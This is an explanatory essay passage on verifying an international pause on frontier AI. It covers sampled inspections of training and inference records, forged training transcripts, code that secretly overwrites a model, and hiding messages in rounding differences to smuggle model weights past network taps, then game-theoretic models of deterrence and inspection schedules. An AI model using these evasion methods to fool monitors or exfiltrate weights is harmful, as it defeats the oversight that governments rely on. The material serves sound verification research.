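Suppose the inspector visits once a quarter and checks 900 records from the past three months, instead of checking ten a day. If the operator starts the 29-day run shown in the table the day after a visit, the next visit still has a 94% chance of detecting it, because the false records are still in the archive. Seeing the inspectors leave therefore doesn't help the operator here, though it did at the spent fuel stores.

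But by the time of that visit, the forbidden model has existed for two months. With daily checks, the average delay would have been about ten days. If detection has a deadline, rare checks can come too late even when the archive is perfect, just as rare visits can. Cankaya likewise notes in a footnote that deterrence requires the consequences to come in time. The inspector can therefore choose the number of checks based on the size of violation it wants to catch, but has to schedule them to suit the critical time.

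Inspectors can recheck archived records with better software, which they cannot do with a camera watched live or a visit. An operator who fools today's test therefore also has to worry about the tests of the next few years. This deters cheating only if a late discovery still brings a penalty.

### False records that pass, and work that leaves none

The formula assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. Baker and colleagues describe forgeries for which this fails. For example, an operator could join genuine parts of several training runs and present them as one run, so that only the joins are wrong. If a transcript has 10,000 segments and one bad join, re-running 100 random segments has a 1% chance of finding it. A quick test on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's weights, works better here than a thorough test on a few.

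An operator could also submit training code that secretly overwrites the model with results computed earlier, and re-running that code would reproduce the record perfectly. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the code and requiring the training data to be in a random order that the inspector can confirm. They warn that these defences are rules of thumb, so new attacks may get past them.

Sampling cannot find work that never produced a record. The taps capture only what crosses the site's boundary, and a hidden training run may send out very little until it is finished. Besides resource accounting, MIRI therefore suggests a test that fills the servers' memory with random data and then retrieves pieces of it, which shows that nothing else is stored there.

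The taps should at least make it hard to get a finished model out, but small mismatches are a weakness. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and sometimes the next word of an answer. If the inspector tolerates such differences, the operator can use them to hide a message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that an operator could hide 0.1 bits per word or word fragment this way. At a site with 200,000 busy chips, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

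The remedy is to reproduce answers exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) does this by imitating Nvidia chips in software, down to the order in which they add numbers. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on a small model with four billion parameters, but has not yet made it efficient.

### What the building needs

Much of the security is physical. MIRI assumes that guards, cameras or sensors continuously monitor everyone who enters, every device they touch, the outer perimeter and the taps' cables. Sensors also check the servers for radio and sound signals. Inspectors examine random samples of the seals, the sensors and the glass splitters.

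The design therefore combines continuous monitoring, which protects the taps and the boundary, with periodic inspections, which test the equipment. The sampled records show what the chips did. If an operator ran a secret cable past the taps, the fingerprints would be accurate but would omit the traffic on that cable.

The sealed room needs even stricter protection because it holds the operator's models and customer data alongside computers that the inspector controls. A leak of a few kilobits a second from the main site might be tolerable, because a useful model is too large to copy quickly at that rate. Cankaya warns that even a few bits leaked from the sealed room could matter.

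Training across several data centers is awkward because a huge volume of data passes between them. Cankaya would have inspectors sample the links between the centers at random and in secret. Hidden data centers remain a separate problem, and Cankaya agreed with a reader that the design would need chip tracking that both sides trust.

### How far along it is

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could verify compliance with rules on data centers within a few years with serious effort. MIRI hopes to be faster by using existing parts. Stock exchanges use network taps to record trades, and engineers have built devices that scrub hidden messages from network traffic at high speed. But nobody has built the complete system or let a skilled team try to defeat it. The most advanced scrubbing device runs on a reprogrammable switch, which Cankaya thinks a treaty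 could not rely on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in roughly a few months.

Cankaya wants the finished system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. One reader doubted this, arguing that exact re-running would require every program and chip at a site to behave predictably, and that any software update could break it. The reader added that this requirement would also burden honest operators and drive them towards unmonitored hardware. Cankaya replied that most software for answering users' questions already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made its latest model fully repeatable. The reader accepted this for answering questions but not for training, where each step depends on all earlier steps, and said no cheap sampled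 check exists for training.

That last claim is too strong, since Shavit's method re-runs short stretches of training from saved versions of the model. But the forged transcripts show that such checks are much less reliable. Cankaya suggests starting with the checks on answers and auditing finished models until training checks are ready. Until then, a treaty that bans training runs would have to rely on evidence that arrives after the ban has been broken.

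## An agreement to pause frontier AI: how much monitoring deters a breakout

Evidence that arrives after a country has broken a ban is still useful if the other side has time to act on it. The economist Gan built a model around this response window, the time a country has to detect and respond to a rival's secret breakout before it succeeds. In the model, two countries stop improving their most capable AI systems but continue their safety research. The leader is six months ahead of the follower, and either could keep advancing in secret.

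Gan takes the lead and the speed of catching up from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. They put the American lead over China at four to eight months, but think China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. A follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so the last part of the gap takes longest to close. In Gan's version, copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, and the follower catches up in 12 months. The forecasters' figures are judgments, and Gan treats them as a scenario rather than an estimate.

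### Four outcomes

Gan gives each outcome a payoff, which is the same for both countries in the main example.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

These numbers come from valuing survival at 1 and control of the technology at 4. The countries share control equally unless one breaks out and takes all of it. A catastrophe would destroy both values. Its probability is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. A country that pauses while its rival advances gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

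Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so both advance and get 1.0, although they could have had 2.5. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reasoned similarly in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, 2026).

Monitoring helps deter a breakout because a country that learns of one in time can restart its own program and turn the breakout into a race. The threat to restart is believable because restarting is worth 1.0 to that country, while waiting is worth only 0.6.

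### The deterrence condition

Suppose that once a country advances in secret, findings arrive at random at an average rate of m a month. The chance that none arrives within a response window of w months is e^(−mw). Write C for the payoff from cooperation, R for the race and U for an unanswered breakout. A secret advance is then worth

R + e^(−mw)(U − R)

on average. The country complies if this is no more than C, which requires e^(−mw) ≤ (C − R)/(U − R). Taking logarithms gives

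m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(U − R)/(C − R)].

The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. With the payoffs in the table, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The window is 12 months at the start, so m must be at least 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

At that rate, a secret advance has only a 32% chance of being detected in time. The one-shot game gives the same threshold, because an undetected breakout gains 0.7 compared with cooperating, a detected one loses 1.5, and 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5) is 32%.

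The other 68% of breakouts would succeed. That is tolerable only if the rival weighs the gamble as the model assumes. A government that misjudges the odds, or values control more than Gan supposes, might still attempt a breakout and would probably succeed. To limit a breakout's chance of success to 10%, the countries would need ln(10)/12, or about 0.19, findings a month, which is six times the rate that lets 68% succeed.

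### What each country will pay

Each country pays for monitoring in advance and joins only if cooperation is still worth at least as much as the race. If one unit of m costs η, this means C − ηm ≥ R, or

m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, and Gan sets η at 27, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. At the start, the deterrent level of monitoring costs each country 0.86, more than half of that gain. Even if both spent the whole gain on monitoring, the chance of a timely finding would reach only 49%.

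An agreement is possible if deterring a breakout takes no more monitoring than both countries will accept. At baseline costs, the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

No evidence supports the figure of 27, and it may be far too high. Rodriguez and Cox discuss Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a verified deal between the United States and China. They estimate that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions, and that the later cost would be perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data center. If monitoring cost a tenth of what Gan assumes, a window of three weeks would be enough. But Gan leaves out the security risk of letting a rival look inside, which some political scientists think is the main reason arms control is rare.

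### Why the window shrinks

In the model, data centers keep growing during the pause, doubling installed compute every six months. Four times the compute doubles the speed of research, so a follower that breaks out after a year does its own research twice as fast as it would have at the start. Copying does not speed up, so the catch-up time falls by less than half.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Average time between findings | Payoff after monitoring costs |
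|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 15 months | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring that deters a breakout gives each country a payoff below the 1.0 it would get from racing, so neither will agree to it. The gap between the two countries' AI systems has not changed, so a government watching only that gap would get no warning.

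If the countries kept monitoring at the initial rate instead, the chance of a timely finding would fall to 24% at month 12 and 17% at month 24. A breakout at month 12 would then be worth 2.67 on average, more than the 2.5 from cooperating.

The last month in which cooperation is possible depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how long a country takes to restart after a finding:

| Cost of monitoring | Immediate restart | Restart takes 1 month | Restart takes 2 months |
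|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Twice the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

(The planned pause lasts 36 months. From month 31.8 it has less time left than a breakout would need, so the model no longer applies.)

At the baseline cost, each month of delay in responding shortens the agreement by about four months. If compute grew twice as fast, the agreement would end at month 10.9. A two-month delay while governments agree on what a finding means could shorten it by almost as much.

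The follower's window shrinks because compute keeps growing, so limiting that growth would be the most direct remedy. Under Gan's equations, if the stock of chips stopped growing on the first day of the pause, the window would stay at about 15 months. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that unused compute is "dry tinder" that could fuel very fast progress if an agreement collapsed. Its scenario therefore includes a plan for both sides to destroy compute.

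Gan proposes that the agreement also require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In simulations of a 36-month pause, this cuts the risk of catastrophe by 32%. Applying the same cut to the game's 10% risk under cooperation raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6 and extends the agreement to month 25.5. This is still well short of the five-year pause in Plan A.

### The same number of visits on three schedules

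Gan's m is an average rate and does not specify when inspectors should visit. Suppose inspectors can detect a breakout only by visiting, and every visit detects any breakout under way. The deterrent level at the start is then an average of 0.383 visits per 12-month window.

| Schedule | Chance of a visit within the window |
|---|---|
| Visits at random moments | 32% |
| One opportunity in every window, used with a probability of 38% | 38% |
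| A visit every 31 months, on dates the operator knows | 0% |

When there are too few visits for every window, it works best to fix the possible visit times in advance and choose randomly which ones to use, as in the deadline game. The fixed timetable fails because a country can start a breakout just after one visit and finish 19 months before the next.

Deterrence requires only 32%, so an inspectorate that draws its dates from fixed opportunities can make 17% fewer visits than one that comes at random moments. At the baseline cost per visit, that would lower the shortest workable window from 6.89 to 5.73 months and keep cooperation possible until about month 24, five months longer than with random moments.

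This result requires the opportunities to be a full window apart, since monthly draws with the same average number of visits would bring the chance back to 32%. Opportunities that far apart work only for evidence that lasts, such as a missing chip.

A fixed timetable with one visit in every window catches every breakout, while the same number of visits at random moments catches 63%. In Gan's example, the countries could afford this many visits at the start if monitoring cost two thirds of its baseline cost.

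Visits have to be more frequent if they sometimes miss a breakout. If they miss half of all breakouts, the inspectorate has to visit at each opportunity with a probability of 64% instead of 32%. If they miss more than 68%, even visiting at every opportunity does not deter a breakout.

Because the window shrinks, evenly spaced inspections that work at first will fail later. Suppose a treaty prescribes one inspection every 12 months. A breakout in the first year would face an inspection before it succeeded. But a country that started just after the first inspection would need only 8.6 months and would finish well before the second. To have an inspection in every window, the inspectorate needs dates at about months 12, 21 and 27. If the other country takes a month to restart, the first date has to be month 11.

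A compute treaty should therefore base the interval between checks on the current response window and shorten that interval as compute grows. Gan likewise suggests tightening the detection standard over time or scheduling an earlier end to the pause.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The payoffs are invented, and small changes to them shift the last date by many months. If the leader expects 55% of the control in a race instead of 50%, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60%, it is month 2.9.

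The catastrophe probabilities in the game are also lower than those in the scenario it is based on, where a race carries an 80% risk and a completed pause 2.3%. At the higher risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, so its threat to race is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. If a race instead carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that it ends almost immediately. Month 18.9 therefore looks like a favourable case rather than a central estimate.

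Gan assumes that findings are always true. Suppose two honest countries face a 10% chance of a false alarm that ends the pause and starts a race. A violator faces the same false alarms, so the monitoring needed for deterrence does not change. But the gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.35, and the last date moves to about month 16. If the chance of a false alarm exceeds about 43%, the agreement cannot start. The monthly compute balances at a large data center would give an honest operator a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Governments would have to investigate such alarms before restarting, which would use up part of the response window.

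The model derives the window only for a breakout by the follower and assumes a constant 12 months for one by the leader. This assumption favors cooperation, because growing compute would help the leader's hidden program too. If the leader's window also starts at 12 months but shrinks as compute grows, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

A breakout takes less time when the rivals are of similar strength. A follower that has as much compute as the leader, is still six months behind and no longer relies on copying would catch up in 4.4 months if it broke out at the start of the pause. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that at the baseline cost, but the agreement could start if monitoring cost half as much.

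Overtaking a paused rival may also not be enough to win. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day passes the waiting leader. But the leader restarts when the pause ends at month 36, and at month 39.6 it still becomes the first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The breakout benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example as a weapon or a way to extract concessions.

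Finally, each country makes one decision at a review date, and a country that advances cannot stop again. A real government could run a secret program for some months, halt it before an inspection and keep what it had learned. That would make deterrence harder. But a government that expects many renewals has more to lose from breaking the agreement, which Gan notes could make cooperation easier.

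### Twelve months or more than a decade

In other work on Plan A, the estimated time for a covert program to succeed is much longer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. A program using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

The estimates differ partly because they measure the time to different end points. Gan's follower has to make up only six months, while the covert program in Plan A has to get through the entire most dangerous period of AI development. Gan's equations can be applied to both cases. They imply that a program with 1.5% of the leader's compute, no new chips and nothing to copy would need about three and a half years to reach the level at which the leader paused, and about 25 years to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every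 field. If it could copy from the leader as fast as Gan's follower does, it would reach the leader's level in about 16 months.

The longer estimate is therefore reassuring only if the covert program can copy little and would do little harm by just catching up with the leader. This suggests that protecting algorithms and models from theft could lengthen the response window as much as finding more chips.

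Finding 98.5% of the chips is ambitious. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, working from public sources, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions had no known owner. Governments with access to manufacturers' customer records could do better. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips, three times as many as in the largest hidden data center that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out, so a state hiding them would probably have to split them among several sites.

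Power use might not reveal them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips consume about 130 megawatts, as much electricity as the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce. They also rely on spies, whistleblowers and interviews, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists mechanisms for finding covert projects as a separate category. Findings from such sources also count towards m, so fewer site visits might be needed than the calculations above imply. Nobody has measured how often any of these sources would produce a finding.

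*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems. But the older IAEA system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Other countries discovered these secret weapons programs, or the governments running them abandoned them, before they produced a bomb, although Iraq came close. Baker concludes that AI inspectors would have to catch violators quickly and reliably.

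The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and Baker recommends that AI verification also start with an incomplete system that governments can expand quickly. Gan's model implies that they should do much of that expansion before the pause begins. Inspection rules for nuclear sites improved over decades, while the response window in the example halves in about two years.

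Detection may also improve too irregularly to keep up. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a contest in which the technology for hiding a weapons program improves steadily and the technology for finding one improves in bursts, often after a crisis. The IAEA, for example, gained its broader inspection powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret program. With the illustrative numbers they chose, detection starts well ahead, but that lead can disappear between bursts. An AI inspectorate that waited for a scandal before asking for more visits would have the same problem, because the response window would keep shrinking while it waited.
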